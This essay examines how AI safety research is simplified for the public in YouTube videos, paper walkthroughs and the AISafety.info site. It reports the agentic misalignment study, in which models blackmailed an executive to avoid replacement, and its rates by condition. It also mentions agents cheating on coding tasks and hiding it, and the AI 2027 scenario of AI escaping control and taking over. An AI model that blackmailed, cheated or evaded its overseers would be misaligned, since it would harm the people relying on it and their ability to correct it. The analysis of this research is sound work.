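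Video makers often have to guess at YouTube's rules. Many YouTubers bleep words like "kill" and "suicide" because they believe YouTube recommends videos with these words less often. The AI in Context team had mixed evidence on this: the MechaHitler film did not appear on one of YouTube's promotional leaderboards despite having enough votes, but its viewing figures looked normal. If the belief is common, it can change the wording of a film about human extinction whether or not it is true.

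### Correcting a published video

A film-maker who finds an error after releasing a video on YouTube can post a correction without re-editing. The maker adds a line to the video's description that begins "Correction:", followed by a time and the right information (YouTube, 2025). A small box then appears when viewers reach that moment, and clicking on it takes them to the correction. The keyword has to be in English, whatever the language of the video. People who watched before the correction was added will not see it unless they return to the video.

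A maker can also pin a comment, though many people watch without reading the comments. YouTube's editing tool can cut a passage but cannot add new words. Taking the video down and posting a new version allows any change, but the new version starts with no views or comments, and old links don't lead to it. Few makers would replace a video with 10 million views to fix one wrong sentence.

Rational Animations has used a video's description to correct an error. Its early video on longtermism, the view that we should give great weight to the far future, cited the philosopher Toby Ord as estimating a 16% chance of human extinction. A viewer pointed out that the figure was for this century only, and the channel added a clarification. Another viewer noticed that the clarification was also wrong, because Ord's estimate covers permanent collapse and permanent dystopia as well as extinction. The channel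 replaced it with wording that this viewer had suggested.

Two errors in a later video were harder to deal with. *RA x ControlAI video* (Frost and Miotti, 2025) contains the script of a film that Rational Animations made with ControlAI, a group that campaigns on the risk of extinction from AI. As the universal approximation theorem appears on screen, the narrator argues that principles of computation suggest a large enough AI model could do any intellectual task a human can. The theorem says, roughly, that a large enough neural network can match any continuous function as closely as one likes. Commenters objected that polynomials and lookup tables of unlimited size can do the same. The theorem does not show that training will find the right network or that the network will work on new cases.

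Writer eventually agreed that the objection was broadly correct and called the error an honest mistake. The channel's scripts and storyboards go through several rounds of feedback, but they did not catch this error. The script's main author still disagreed with the objection when Writer last asked. A channel needs someone with the authority to decide whether a disputed claim is an error, or the correction may never appear. YouTube's pop-up is also a poor fit for this correction, because viewers need to know that one reason for the conclusion no longer holds, which is hard to explain in a line or two.

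The other error was an outdated claim. The film says that "the founders of every top AI company" have spoken out about the risk of human extinction. A commenter knew of no such statement from Liang Wenfeng, the founder of the Chinese company DeepSeek. Writer replied that the team had written the line before DeepSeek became a top lab and had not noticed that it needed changing. Writer did not mention a correction to the video in either reply, although a timed note changing "every" to "several" would have been enough.

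The ending, which asks viewers to support ControlAI, may also become dated. Writer agreed with a commenter that general advice would have lasted better, because the video now depends on one organisation's reputation. A team can avoid some of these problems by rereading the script in the week of release and checking each use of "now", "every" and "latest".

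## What is kept and lost when an argument is simplified

Simplifying an argument for a video script can change it without making any sentence false. The script may leave out a condition, or make something that researchers thought possible sound expected. A viewer who knows the right date can easily spot a wrong one, but can only find these changes by going back to the source.

### Learned goals and the agent that ran past the coin

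Robert Miles's videos on learned goals draw on *Risks from Learned Optimization* (2019), a theoretical paper led by Evan Hubinger. Training searches for weights that lower a score called the loss. Hubinger and his co-authors asked what happens if this search finds a model that is itself an optimiser, meaning that it searches through possible plans or outputs for those that best meet its own objective. They called such a model a mesa-optimiser, and asked when trained models will be optimisers, including when they should not be, and what objective such a model would have.

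On AXRP (2021), a podcast of interviews with safety researchers, Hubinger divided alignment into two parts. Outer alignment means matching the loss function to what people want, and inner alignment means matching the model's own objective to the loss function. Inner alignment in this sense is a problem only if the model has its own objective, and a useful model may not have one.

Miles explained the idea in a 2021 video, *The OTHER AI Alignment Problem: Mesa-Optimizers and Inner Alignment*. He kept the paper's awkward vocabulary, even in the title, so viewers who want to check him can find the paper by searching for its terms. The condition that the AI is a mesa-optimiser is easier to lose than the vocabulary. An unsigned written answer, also titled *The OTHER AI Alignment Problem*, has a longer version and a one-sentence version. The longer version defines inner alignment as making sure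 that, if the AI is a mesa-optimiser, its objective equals the one that training used. The one-sentence version refers to the goal "an AI ends up pursuing" without the "if", which implies that every AI pursues one. The writer obviously knew about the condition and presumably left it out to save space.

Popular writing can keep the qualification that the one-sentence answer lost, which is that training doesn't always produce a program that plans. In *Deceptively Aligned Mesa-Optimizers*, the blogger Scott Alexander describes a program that tells dogs from cats. It doesn't plan or want to know the answer. It carries out learned behaviour, like an insect that recognises its mate by a red dot and so tries to mate with the Japanese flag. He adds that training could "in theory" produce something that does plan. His explanation takes a few lines. The forum post *Mesa-Optimization*, which is for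 people who find the existing written explanations too hard, keeps the qualification with one word, saying that an optimiser "sometimes" produces another optimiser.

After Langosco and colleagues ran their CoinRun experiment, in which an agent learned to run to the end of the level instead of to the coin, Miles returned to the subject in a video called *We Were Right! Real Inner Misalignment* (2021). The title is partly fair, because theorists had warned that a system could earn the right reward in training and then competently do something else, and now anyone could watch it happen. But the footage can't show whether the agent searches through plans for ones that reach the end of the level. A simpler agent with a habit of moving right and jumping over obstacles would look the same on screen. The experiment supports the claim that systems can learn the wrong goal, in a loose sense of "goal",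 but doesn't settle whether trained models are optimisers.

Another unsigned answer, headed *The OTHER AI Alignment Problem*, has the same gap. Its writer notes that current systems contain no explicit representation of an inner target, then cites CoinRun to show how far that target can differ from the training target.

The simplification is still worthwhile for a beginner. Few people will remember the definition of a mesa-optimiser a week later, but most will probably remember an agent leaping past a coin. If they learn the definition, they will have an example to connect it to.

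### The blackmail experiment

Simplifying an argument removes the conditions from its numbers even more easily than from its definitions. The widely repeated claim that an AI chose blackmail 96% of the time comes from *Agentic misalignment*, which Anthropic, the maker of Claude, released in June 2025.

The researchers had 16 models play Alex, an agent that reads a fictional company's email and can send messages without approval. Alex's instructions made serving American interests its main goal. From the emails, Alex learned that the company was adopting a more global outlook, that an executive called Kyle would replace it that day with a model that shared this outlook, and that Kyle was having an affair. The emails also implied that colleagues had already failed to change Kyle's mind, that the chief executive and the board were out of reach, and that Kyle's likely successors agreed with him.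 The researchers wrote the emails this way to make blackmail look like the only way to protect the goal. They also repeatedly rewrote the prompts to make two Claude models more likely to misbehave.

Claude Opus 4, one of those two, gave these results:

| What the model faced | Share of runs with blackmail |
|---|---|
| A goal that clashed with the company's, and a threat of replacement | 96% |
| The same, plus instructions that included not using personal affairs as leverage | 37% |
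| A threat of replacement only | 86% |
| Neither a clash nor a threat | 0% |
| A threat, and the model stated that the situation was real | 55.1% |
| A threat, and the model stated that it was in a test | 6.5% |

The last two rows come from 500 runs in which the researchers told the model to decide first whether it was in a test. They suggest that artificial tests may understate the problem. However, the researchers did not randomly assign the model's belief about whether it was in a test, and as Anthropic points out, a model's stated reasoning may not reflect what produces its behaviour.

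GPT-4.1 blackmailed Kyle in 80% of runs when it had both a goal and a threat, but in almost none when it had only a threat, so "AI will blackmail people to survive" fits Claude Opus 4 much better than GPT-4.1. Four of the 16 models blackmailed him in 15% of runs or fewer, even under the main conditions. Anthropic's own page had already simplified these results before any film-maker read the study. Its first chart leaves out those four models and shows five others, all between 79% and 96%, though it refers readers to the full set further down.

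The AI in Context film on AI 2027 came out 19 days after the study. Its presenter, Floyd, doesn't mention the experiment, so the film reports none of these conditions. In the narration that 80,000 Hours later ran on its podcast, he mentions other cases to show that today's systems already misbehave. Some hacked a computer to win at chess, or cheated on a coding task and then learned to hide it. He gives no rates or conditions for these either.

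The complaint about shorter videos comes from *谁在给我们制造 AI 焦虑* ("Who is making us anxious about AI?", 2026), an article on the Chinese business site Huxiu. Its writer argues that headlines and short videos repeated the 96% figure without the conditions that produced it, but names no videos. The writer restores several of those conditions, including the model's lack of other options, and mentions the control runs without blackmail. Yet the article's summary gives the rate in a "normal environment" as zero, when that figure is for runs with neither a threat nor a clash of goals. The writer also leaves out the 86% rate under a threat alone and the higher rate when the model stated that the situation was real. Both findings make the result more worrying, so leaving them out shows that people who want to calm an audience can drop conditions too.

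The reassuring facts also go out of date. In June 2025, Anthropic knew of no such behaviour in real deployments, and the Huxiu article repeated this 15 months later. OpenAI has since published cases of its agents misbehaving in the real world, and METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, has investigated how agents behaved in a hacking incident involving OpenAI and Hugging Face, a site for sharing models. These incidents are not evidence of blackmail, but a video made now shouldn't suggest that agents misbehave only in tests.

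A fair summary of the experiment takes less than 20 seconds to say aloud. Researchers placed a model in a fictional company, removed its honest options and tuned the prompts to provoke blackmail, and it blackmailed an executive in 96 of 100 runs. It never did so when there was no threat and no conflict of goals.

### The AI 2027 film

Floyd had a harder job with *AI 2027*, because his source is long and a forecast has no results to check it against. In *AI 2027* (2025), Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues imagine month by month how AI systems might take over AI research, escape human control and, in one of two endings, wipe out humanity. The charity 80,000 Hours promised, in *The AI 2027 scenario and what it means* (2025), a film that would explain the scenario and cover some criticisms and counterarguments.

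The film keeps the plot, the dates and both endings, and it teaches better than the source. Floyd explains degrees of misalignment by comparing successive AI systems to familiar characters. One is like Leslie Knope, the earnest official in the sitcom *Parks and Recreation*, who shares her department's goals but can be too nice to tell the truth. The next is like a company that cuts corners because someone told it to maximise profit and forgot to add "within the law". The last hides that its goals differ from ours. Viewers who remember these three examples will understand misalignment better than those who have learned a definition.

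Floyd states other claims more strongly than the scenario does. The scenario begins with "We predict", and its authors call the early arrival of superintelligence "strikingly plausible". Floyd opens by stating the prediction as fact and attributes it only in his next sentence. He then says that the report "predicts the extinction of the human race" unless people make different choices. Scott Alexander, one of the report's authors, was more tentative in *Introducing AI 2027*. He wrote that AI could move against humans as early as 2030 if it is misaligned, but he answered "Sort of no" when he asked himself whether the team really expected things to go this fast.

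By then the lead author, Daniel Kokotajlo, had moved his median for the take-off to 2028, meaning he thought it as likely to come later than that as earlier. He still considered 2027 the most likely year. A viewer could easily take the scenario's name, AI 2027, to mean that the forecasters expected it all by that year. Floyd links to a post about the 2028 median in the video's description but doesn't mention it in the narration.

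Critics complained first about missing caveats. AI 2027's dates depend heavily on its authors' judgement and on a model whose structure, some critics argued, largely determines the answer regardless of the data. They also depend on METR's graph of time horizons (the length of task, measured by how long it takes a skilled human, that an AI model completes with a 50% success rate). Floyd explains none of this, but tells viewers that in 2021 Kokotajlo foresaw chatbots, controls on chip exports and training runs costing $100 million. These predictions are a good reason to listen to Kokotajlo, but they don't explain how he arrived at a date or how unsure he is of it.

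The other complaint was about expert agreement. About three-quarters of the way through, Floyd plays clips of people who disagree with the scenario. He comments, "None of these experts are questioning whether we're headed for a wild future", and adds that they only disagree about when. But two of the speakers raise objections that aren't about timing. One calls the easy success of alignment in the happier ending a fantasy, and another thinks the public would refuse both endings.

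Floyd tells his viewers that it is starting to look as if no fundamental challenge to building artificial general intelligence remains. As a description of what experts in general think, that would be plainly wrong. Critics pointed to a 2025 survey by AAAI, a scientific society for AI researchers, in which 76% of respondents thought that scaling up current approaches was unlikely to produce artificial general intelligence. Kokotajlo was more careful when 80,000 Hours interviewed him, and acknowledged a "diversity of opinion" even inside the AI companies.

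Floyd was talking only about "these experts", but viewers tend to forget a qualifier like "these". In a newsletter post also called *AI 2027*, one viewer credits him with the point that most disagreement among experts isn't about what will happen.

The best defence of Floyd is that he never asks viewers to believe the dates. He thinks it "very unlikely" that events will go exactly as the scenario describes, and he calls it plausible but not a prophecy. He concludes that very capable AI could come soon, that we shouldn't expect to be ready for it, and that a few people could end up controlling it. These conclusions could all be true even if the scenario is wrong by several years. Eli Lifland, who co-wrote the scenario, accepted a similar defence on AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), which was that many of its details are unlikely, but any real future will also be full of unlikely details,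 and that the writers tried to get the most important points right.

This answers the charge that the film is science fiction, but not the charge about experts, because a viewer can't take into account disagreement she has never heard of. Floyd's reservations also begin 26 and a half minutes into a film of about 35 minutes, and most viewers had probably stopped watching by then.

### How the criticism has aged

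The scenario's dates have held up better than many critics expected, although progress lagged at first. In February 2026, Lifland and Kokotajlo estimated in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) that measurable progress was at about 65% of the scenario's pace, and they later revised this to about 75%. At 65%, the story's year of explosive progress would instead run from late 2027 to mid-2029. Kokotajlo had meanwhile moved his own forecast later and then earlier again. His median for when an AI company would rather lose its human programmers than its AI ones moved from late 2029 to mid-2028, according to AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026).

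In November 2026, METR estimated that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as it had historically, though anything from 1.3 to 3 times would not be surprising. It guessed that AI caused perhaps 80% of the acceleration. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) calculated in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that this would put the speed-up from AI five months ahead of the scenario. They all now think that AI able to replace the best human AI researchers will probably arrive in 2027, unless companies or governments deliberately slow down. Two weeks after METR's estimate, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that publicly available models were also progressing fast, and that this progress was increasingly hard to measure.

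Anyone who dismissed the film because its dates seemed absurd therefore has reason to reconsider. The AAAI survey is also weaker evidence now, because its respondents answered before most of this happened.

The audience needed the missing caveats even if the forecast turns out roughly right, and the forecasters have partly conceded this. Transformer's *Against the METR graph* quotes the AI Futures Project as calling METR's benchmark the best one available for extrapolating to very capable AI. But Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead wrote in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (August 2026) that their method of forecasting from it had "huge weaknesses". It is unclear whether any time horizon would show that AI could take over all coding, and if so, which one. People also disagree about how sharply the curve will bend upwards, and their answers lead to vastly different dates. The team now prefers to start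 its forecasts from how much AI speeds up programmers.

Experts also still disagree, so Floyd's line about them is not true, though it is closer to the truth than it was in 2025. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared the forecasts with data on how OpenAI and Google use AI internally. At an 80% success rate, the original scenario implied tasks more than 110 times as long as those AI could handle inside either company. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR's staff asked models to design new evaluations and judged none of the designs useful. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There's No Time*, follows prominent people who have shortened their forecasts, but also devotes a section to the many remaining sceptics.

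These figures measure how fast AI is improving, not how likely the scenario's darker ending is. It is a separate question whether such systems would deceive the people who built them, and another whether those people would notice in time. Both questions become more urgent as progress speeds up.

### Common losses and gains

When a script is too long, writers usually cut an argument's conditions first, because these sit in subordinate clauses. Conditions are also the easiest part to restore, since saying "if the AI is a mesa-optimiser" takes two seconds.

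Stories convey probabilities less well than explanations do, because the writer has to pick a year and an ending. Simplified versions usually include dissent in some form, but the presenter chooses the clips and tells the audience how to interpret them.

The distinction between possible and likely is the hardest loss to notice, because it can disappear without anyone exaggerating. Suppose a story has four turning points, and each has a 70% chance of going as told if the earlier ones did. The whole story then has a 24% chance of happening, but the video shows every step happening. The makers can fairly answer that other routes lead to the same ending, which makes the ending more likely than this particular story. But a video that shows only one route gives viewers no way to judge how much more likely.

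In return, viewers get a concrete picture that they will probably remember, though nobody seems to have tested this for these videos. Viewers also far outnumber readers. About a million people visited the AI 2027 website in its first few weeks, while the film has passed 10 million views.

A video can also lead people to read more, or let them skip the reading. The newsletter writer who repeated Floyd's point about experts called the full scenario "a tough read" and recommended the film instead. *Superintelligence?*, a critique on a University of Texas website, calls the film "wildly speculative" and responds by explaining how language models learn and what might hold them back. Floyd invites a similar response at the end of the film, when he asks viewers to tell him what they found least plausible.

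A vivid example can also be accurate. Alexander's dog-and-cat program is memorable because it conveys the argument's condition by showing a trained system that has no goals. A vivid scene is risky when it shows the disputed claim already coming true.

### A check for viewers

These questions take a few minutes with the source open, and most makers link to it in the description.

1. What did the researchers set up to get this result, and what happened when they took it away? In the blackmail experiment, removing both the threat and the clash of goals took Claude Opus 4 from 96% to zero.
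2. Are the verbs the same? If the source has "could" or "plausible" and the presenter has "will" or "predicts", the claim has grown.
3. Who disagrees, and is it about the date, the mechanism or the outcome? Listen to the critics' own words before the presenter's summary of them.
4. When did someone last check this? Look for a newer figure before repeating one about what AI can do, or about what it has never done.

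## Channels that walk through research papers

In a paper walkthrough, a presenter comments on a new paper with its pages on screen, which makes it easier for viewers to check the video against its source. The presenter starts with the question the researchers asked, explains their method, often by drawing on the page, and then works through the figures, where newcomers tend to get stuck. A good walkthrough also covers the research's limits, such as which models the researchers tested and what else could explain the result. Unlike the channels that explain alignment to beginners, these are mostly for people who know the basics and want to hear what is new.

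### From three hours to a few minutes

Yannic Kilcher, a machine-learning researcher with about 294,000 subscribers, reads papers almost page by page. Kilcher (2025) finished going through a long Anthropic paper in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model (Part 2)*, four weeks after he started it. He usually covers one paper per video and puts its name in the title, so viewers can easily find the original. Most of the papers he covers are about building better models, but one argues that safety training changes little beyond the first few words of a model's answer.

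Neel Nanda, who runs the mechanistic interpretability team at Google DeepMind and used to work at Anthropic, comments on papers in his own field. Mechanistic interpretability tries to work out what the parts of a neural network do. In *A Walkthrough of A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, Nanda talks for three hours about a paper he helped write. He says which parts he finds under-appreciated, which are a bit of a waste of time, and which he thinks do or don't replicate, meaning that other people get the same result when they repeat the work. An outsider could hardly provide this commentary, but Nanda tells viewers that he is judging his own work and that his co-authors may disagree. In a later video, he got only partway through another paper he had worked on. He still urged other researchers to try the format, because he thought it far more useful for the effort than writing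 papers.

AI Explained is closer to a news programme. Its host, whom Big Think names as Philip L, works largely from system cards, the long reports that developers publish on their testing of a new model. In April 2026, he covered the 244-page card for Anthropic's Claude Mythos in a 28-minute video, and advertised that he had read all of it himself, with "no AI summary". The video's chapter on alignment and awareness lasts five minutes. He also uses news reports and, in some episodes, scores from Simple Bench, a test he wrote, which gives viewers a result that doesn't come from the developer.

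Two Minute Papers, by the graphics researcher Károly Zsolnai-Fehér, has 1.8 million subscribers, the largest audience of the four. Its videos, which usually run well over two minutes, show a striking result and explain why it is exciting, with much less detail about the method. A title like "Anthropic Found Out Why AIs Go Insane" (February 2026) identifies who did the research but not what they measured.

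AI Explained is clearly still active. Its page on Summify, *AI Explained*, which summarises the channel's videos, lists one from 10 November 2026 about Claude Fable 5.2. Summify's *Two Minute Papers* page lists videos up to 1 June 2026, though the last two feature Google research leaders, Jeff Dean and Demis Hassabis, and don't appear to be about a single paper. Kilcher's status is less clear. A public index of his uploads runs only to July 2025 and lists five for that year, after 13 in the last eight months of 2024. His podcast feed, *Yannic Kilcher Videos (Audio Only)*, stopped in October 2023 although he kept posting videos, so a gap in one feed is weak evidence that a presenter has quit. The newest post on Nanda's *Mechanistic Interpretability* page dates from July 2023, so his walkthroughs are best treated as an archive.

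### One paper at four lengths

The Anthropic paper that Kilcher read, *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* by Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), shows what a walkthrough can add. According to the one-sentence abstract in Kilcher's video description, the researchers used their "circuit tracing" method to study the internal mechanisms of a model, Claude 3.5 Haiku. This doesn't tell a newcomer what they did or what they found. In a short blog entry, *27th March 2025*, Willison (2025) adds the finding that the model used similar circuits for the same prompt in three languages. Circuits are groups of connected parts that do a job together.

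A walkthrough is long enough to explain the method. The researchers built a substitute for parts of the model from "features", components that each tend to respond to something recognisable. For a single prompt, they drew a graph of which features influenced which, then changed features inside the real model to see whether its answer changed as the graph predicted. When asked for the capital of the state containing Dallas, Haiku answers Austin, and the graph has a "Texas" step in between. After the researchers replaced the Texas features with California ones, Haiku answered Sacramento. A presenter can follow that path across the figure with a cursor and explain that the graph alone might only be a plausible story about the model, so the swap is better evidence because it tested a prediction that could have failed.

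The paper is still the place to find out how often this works. Lindsey and colleagues report that their graphs gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. They chose the published examples from these successes, and even those examples capture only part of what the model computes. A presenter may well mention these limits, but viewers are more likely to remember the Dallas example. The paper also includes interactive graphs and the results of changing each group of features. *Circuit Tracing*, a second paper that Willison lists beside the first, explains how the researchers built the substitute model.

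### Which papers viewers never hear about

Most new research gets no walkthrough. Researchers in physics, mathematics, computer science and some other fields post papers on arXiv, a free server, usually before other experts have reviewed them. *Fair Moderation, Equitable Access, and AI* (Boboris, 2026) reports that arXiv received 40,363 submissions in September 2026, about twice as many as in September 2024 and four times as many as in September 2016. AI tools are contributing to the increase. On 1 October, arXiv limited each submitter to two papers a month while it worked out better rules, but October's total was still 42,000, according to Times Higher Education's *Submissions to preprint server keep rising despite author cap* (2026).

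Only a small share of these papers concern AI safety. If the share is one in a hundred, that is still about 400 papers a month, and a presenter who discusses one a week covers 1% of them. Viewers' impression of the field therefore depends heavily on how the presenter chooses papers.

The choices lean towards a few big companies. Anthropic comes up in all eight episodes that AI Explained published between mid-January and early April 2026, partly because it was in the news for several releases and a dispute with the Pentagon. Philip also linked to less famous work, including a paper on the reliability of AI agents. Still, someone who watched only this channel could easily conclude that AI research happens at three or four firms. A regular viewer of Two Minute Papers would get a different picture, since several of its titles from early 2026 are about simulating fire and other physics.

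Kilcher covered only four papers in the first seven months of 2025. One of them, *DeepSeekMath*, was almost a year old when his video came out, six days after the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, the model that made the paper's training method famous. Waiting makes it easier to tell which papers mattered, but viewers then hear about a paper only after it is well known, and they don't hear about important papers that were overlooked.

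Written lists cover more papers than video channels do. In *LLM Research Papers*, Raschka (2026) organises the papers he bookmarked from January to May and warns that the list is incomplete. Video channels also leave papers out, usually without a warning. Even skimming the titles on a written list can show viewers which subjects a favourite presenter never covers.

### How errors get in

Presenters work fast because viewers want the news quickly. In February 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI released models 26 minutes apart, and AI Explained's breakdown of about 250 pages of reports is dated 6 February, the day after. At two minutes a page, the reading alone would take more than eight hours. A presenter working at that speed can easily miss a footnote that limits a result or copy a number from the wrong row of a table, and there is no reviewer to catch the mistake. Nobody has published a count of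 such mistakes for any of the four channels, so it is hard to say how common they are or which format produces the most.

A presenter can also read a paper accurately but pass on a slanted framing. Lindsey and colleagues write in their abstract about a model's "internal mechanisms", but Anthropic announced the work under the title *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model*. A presenter who starts from the announcement introduces the idea that the model has thoughts before showing any of the paper's figures. In May 2026, the blogger Dubach made a similar complaint about a newer Anthropic method, which translates a model's internal activity into readable English. He thought the method worked well, but that the press release left out three structural problems the researchers had acknowledged in the paper. Reading the whole paper protects a presenter from the framing and omissions of an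 announcement, but not from the researchers' choice of which examples to show.

Walkthrough videos can go out of date as research moves on. Authors can replace a paper on arXiv with a new version at the same address, so a number in a walkthrough may no longer be in the paper when a viewer follows the link. On *Transformer Circuit Videos*, Transformer Circuits' page of informal talks, the interpretability researchers helpfully warn that errors are "very possible" and that a later paper has superseded the first couple of videos. Presenters also change their minds. A student who has seen only Nanda's early walkthroughs would not know that he later told 80,000 Hours he had become "a big convert to probes", which are simple detectors that researchers train to pick out something specific in a model's internal activity.

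### Summaries and podcasts made by AI

A reader who can't find a walkthrough can have a language model summarise the paper in under a minute. Readers can get an explanation of any of the 40,363 papers this way, although they still have to decide which one to ask about. They can also ask the model follow-up questions, which they can't do with a recorded video.

The main danger is overgeneralisation, where a summary leaves out the details that limit a conclusion. For example, "The graphs gave useful insight for a quarter of the prompts tried on one model" becomes "researchers can now see how AI thinks". *Generalization Bias in Large Language Model Summarization of Scientific Research* (2025) compared 4,900 summaries by ten models with the original texts. Most of the models drew broader conclusions than the originals, even when asked for accuracy. DeepSeek, ChatGPT-4o and LLaMA 3.3 70B did so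 in 26–73% of cases.

The researchers also compared AI summaries with human ones and concluded that the AI summaries were "nearly five times more likely" to contain broad generalisations. That figure is an odds ratio of 4.85, which is different from a ratio of probabilities. If 20% of human summaries overgeneralised, the odds would be 1 to 4. Multiplying those odds by 4.85 would mean that about 55% of AI summaries overgeneralised, which is less than three times the human rate. The bias is still large, but a presenter or model that repeated the abstract's wording would probably exaggerate it.

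All ten models date from early 2025 or before, and developers have since released much stronger ones, so these percentages are not a reliable guide to summaries made today. Newer models may well be more careful, but researchers would need to test that. The results also don't show that walkthroughs are more faithful, because the researchers compared written summaries, and a presenter talking a few hours after a release may overgeneralise too.

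AI can also make the audio. The maker of the podcast *AI Peer Review* feeds papers to NotebookLM, a Google tool that turns documents into spoken discussions, to produce episodes of about 20 minutes. The podcast's description credits NotebookLM with all the audio but also invites listeners to "consider it peer-reviewed research". In peer review, experts examine a paper and can demand changes, and an AI-made discussion is no substitute for that. The tool seems safer when researchers use it on their own papers. A Duke University laboratory did this for *A Podcast Created with Google's Notebook LM*, so the people who posted the audio were well placed to notice mistakes.

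### Keeping up without mistaking it for reading

A walkthrough is a good way to decide whether a paper is worth an afternoon of reading, but it is a bad basis for citing the paper. After an hour with a fluent presenter, viewers can feel they understand it well enough to do so. The following routine adds perhaps half an hour. It is untested, but it borrows from the experiments on the illusion of understanding, in which students became less confident when they had to apply what they had watched.

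Before watching a video, viewers can open the paper, note its date and version, read the abstract, and write down what they think the researchers measured. They can then pause at the main figure, before the presenter explains it, and decide what result would have counted against the researchers' claim. In the Dallas example, that result would be Haiku still answering Austin after the swap to California.

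After closing the video, viewers can write the finding in a sentence that includes the model, how often the result appeared and what the researchers compared it with. Most people won't be able to fill in one of these details. They can look for it in the paper and read the section on limitations too. Someone who did this for the Anthropic paper would have "about a quarter of the prompts" in their notes, next to the memorable example. It also helps to label the note "watched" and to check for a new version or a follow-up before repeating the claim months later.

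You can offset the presenter's choices by picking one paper a month that none of your channels covered, from a list like Raschka's or from arXiv's own listings, and reading it without help. This will take much longer than watching a video, and some of these papers will turn out to be dull or wrong, which is easy to forget if you only watch highlights.

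## The aisafety.info question-and-answer site and its chatbot

Someone who gets stuck on a term in a video or paper can look it up on AISafety.info, where volunteers and a few paid writers have written more than 300 articles. A chatbot called Stampy answers questions the articles don't cover.

AISafety.info covers only part of AI safety. In *What is this site about?*, the team says it concentrates on dangers that could cause human extinction, come from future systems able to outsmart people, and arise because an AI acts in ways its designers and users did not intend. Fraud with cloned voices, for example, falls outside that focus. The team wants to inform people about the risk without advocating a particular policy, and it tries to represent all the major positions when people in the field substantially disagree. Read strictly, that aim doesn't extend to the views of a computer scientist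 outside the field who thinks the worry is misplaced.

### From a chat server to a website

Robert Miles's chat server was on Discord, and its question-posting bot was called Stampy, a name that recalls his stamp-collecting machine. Volunteers turned the answers into a wiki and then a website, and added material from Effective Altruism Forum question threads that were open to complete beginners. Some people told them that Stampy wasn't serious enough for some readers, so they built a more sober version, Alignment.Wiki, which they expected to move to the site's present address. By April 2023, according to AISafety.info's *AI Safety + Alignment Q&A Chatbot* (2023), the volunteers were running the Discord bot, the question site and a search tool that was turning into a chatbot.

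That year the team also began to pay writers. The *AI Safety Info Distillation Fellowship* offered up to five people $2,500 a month for three months of full-time editing, or up to $37,500 in total. "Distillation" means rewriting research in shorter, clearer form. A second round ran from July to October. To find fellows, AISafety.info held a writing weekend in June with Apart Research, which organises research hackathons. The best four entrants won between $100 and $1,000, and one serious entrant chosen at random won $200. The organisers also considered how much each applicant had helped other writers. More weekends followed in August and October.

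### How a question becomes an article

The participants' guide for the June weekend shows how a reader could look up a topic such as Cartesian frames, a mathematical way of describing an agent and its surroundings. The reader typed the term into the search box and, if no finished article came up, clicked "I'm asking something else" to look for a draft. If nobody had started one, the reader could request an answer. AISafety.info's *New Distillations on Stampy's AI Safety Info* promised that one of the writers would work on it, however basic or advanced the question.

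A writer then claimed the question and drafted a few paragraphs, with links to further reading, in a shared Google document. Each draft had one main author, and others could comment or suggest changes. AISafety.info let authors start from a language model's draft if they marked it as such, took responsibility for anything the model had made up, and knew the subject well enough to notice. The last condition is the weak one because new writers have to judge their own understanding, which the physics experiments suggest people do badly.

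The author next asked for feedback in a new Discord thread. The author was supposed to call in the reviewers, the usual route to publication, only after getting plenty of feedback and only if highly confident. The main author had the final say during the weekend, but the site's editors could change the text before publishing it. According to AISafety.info's *Stampy UI*, a program then copied the document into Coda, an online database that supplied the website's text.

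After an article was published, readers could click an edit button beside it to open the underlying document and leave comments or suggestions for the editors to review. This is a much better way to fix mistakes than anything YouTube offers film-makers, provided that an editor is there to deal with the suggestions.

The team asked for help of this kind in October 2023, when it had 280 articles online and hundreds more in draft. AISafety.info's *Stampy's AI Safety Info soft launch* listed factual and logical errors first among the things to look for, but the public replies were mostly about clarity and layout. One reader tried the introduction as a complete beginner and stopped at the statement that AI systems had "grown increasingly capable", asking what they were capable of. The team agreed to add some text and links, but pointed out that an overview can't justify every claim and stay short.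 Another reader found that opened questions piled up on the page until it was impossible to tell which had led to which. Experts may have left corrections in the documents themselves, but the launch drew little public review of the content.

### How the chatbot finds and writes an answer

Stampy's chatbot began as an attempt to win a $5,000 prize, which a LessWrong user called ArthurB had offered for a program that could talk newcomers through common misunderstandings about alignment. Lemoine, Lemoine and Lee (2023) built it as students at McGill University and presented it in *Introducing AlignmentSearch*. AISafety.info's volunteers developed it further.

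Both chatbots use retrieval-augmented generation, in which a language model answers from passages that a search has just fetched. A model working alone depends on what it learned in training, so it may know nothing of recent work and may invent a source when someone asks for one. AISafety.info's *AI Safety Chatbot* sets out the steps:

1. Programs copy papers, books and blog posts from chosen sources into a database and regularly look for new ones.
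2. The software cuts each text into passages of a fixed size. AlignmentSearch used about 220 tokens (words or parts of words) and attached the author's name and the title to each passage.
3. A separate model converts every passage into a list of numbers called an embedding. Passages with similar meanings get similar numbers, even if they have few words in common. This cost the students about $50 for their whole collection.
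4. When a visitor asks a question, the software converts it in the same way and fetches the passages whose numbers are closest.
5. A language model receives the question, the passages and instructions on how to cite them, and writes an answer.
6. The visitor sees the answer with links to the texts that the passages came from.

Citations make an answer easier to check, but the answer can still be wrong. The search may fetch a passage that uses the same words as the question but is about a different topic. A 220-token passage can also lose its context, so an objection that the writer raises in order to reject may look like the writer's own opinion. Or the model may misstate a passage while linking to it correctly.

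When a reader asked AlignmentSearch why people think AI is an existential risk, its reply included numbered citations and mentioned self-improving superintelligence and people being turned into paper clips, but never explained why a machine would do this. The students who built it agreed that it sometimes had trouble with basic questions.

When choosing texts, the students left out LessWrong posts with negative karma, a score set by users' votes. That probably removed a lot of nonsense, but it would also have removed any sound objections that were unpopular.

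### What visitors got from it

In the first prototype, the model answered every question and the site offered human-written articles only as follow-ups. According to AISafety.info's *How does the Stampy chatbot work?*, visitors now get a human-written answer when one exists and a generated one otherwise. The team admits that Stampy will sometimes make things up and tells people to check its sources.

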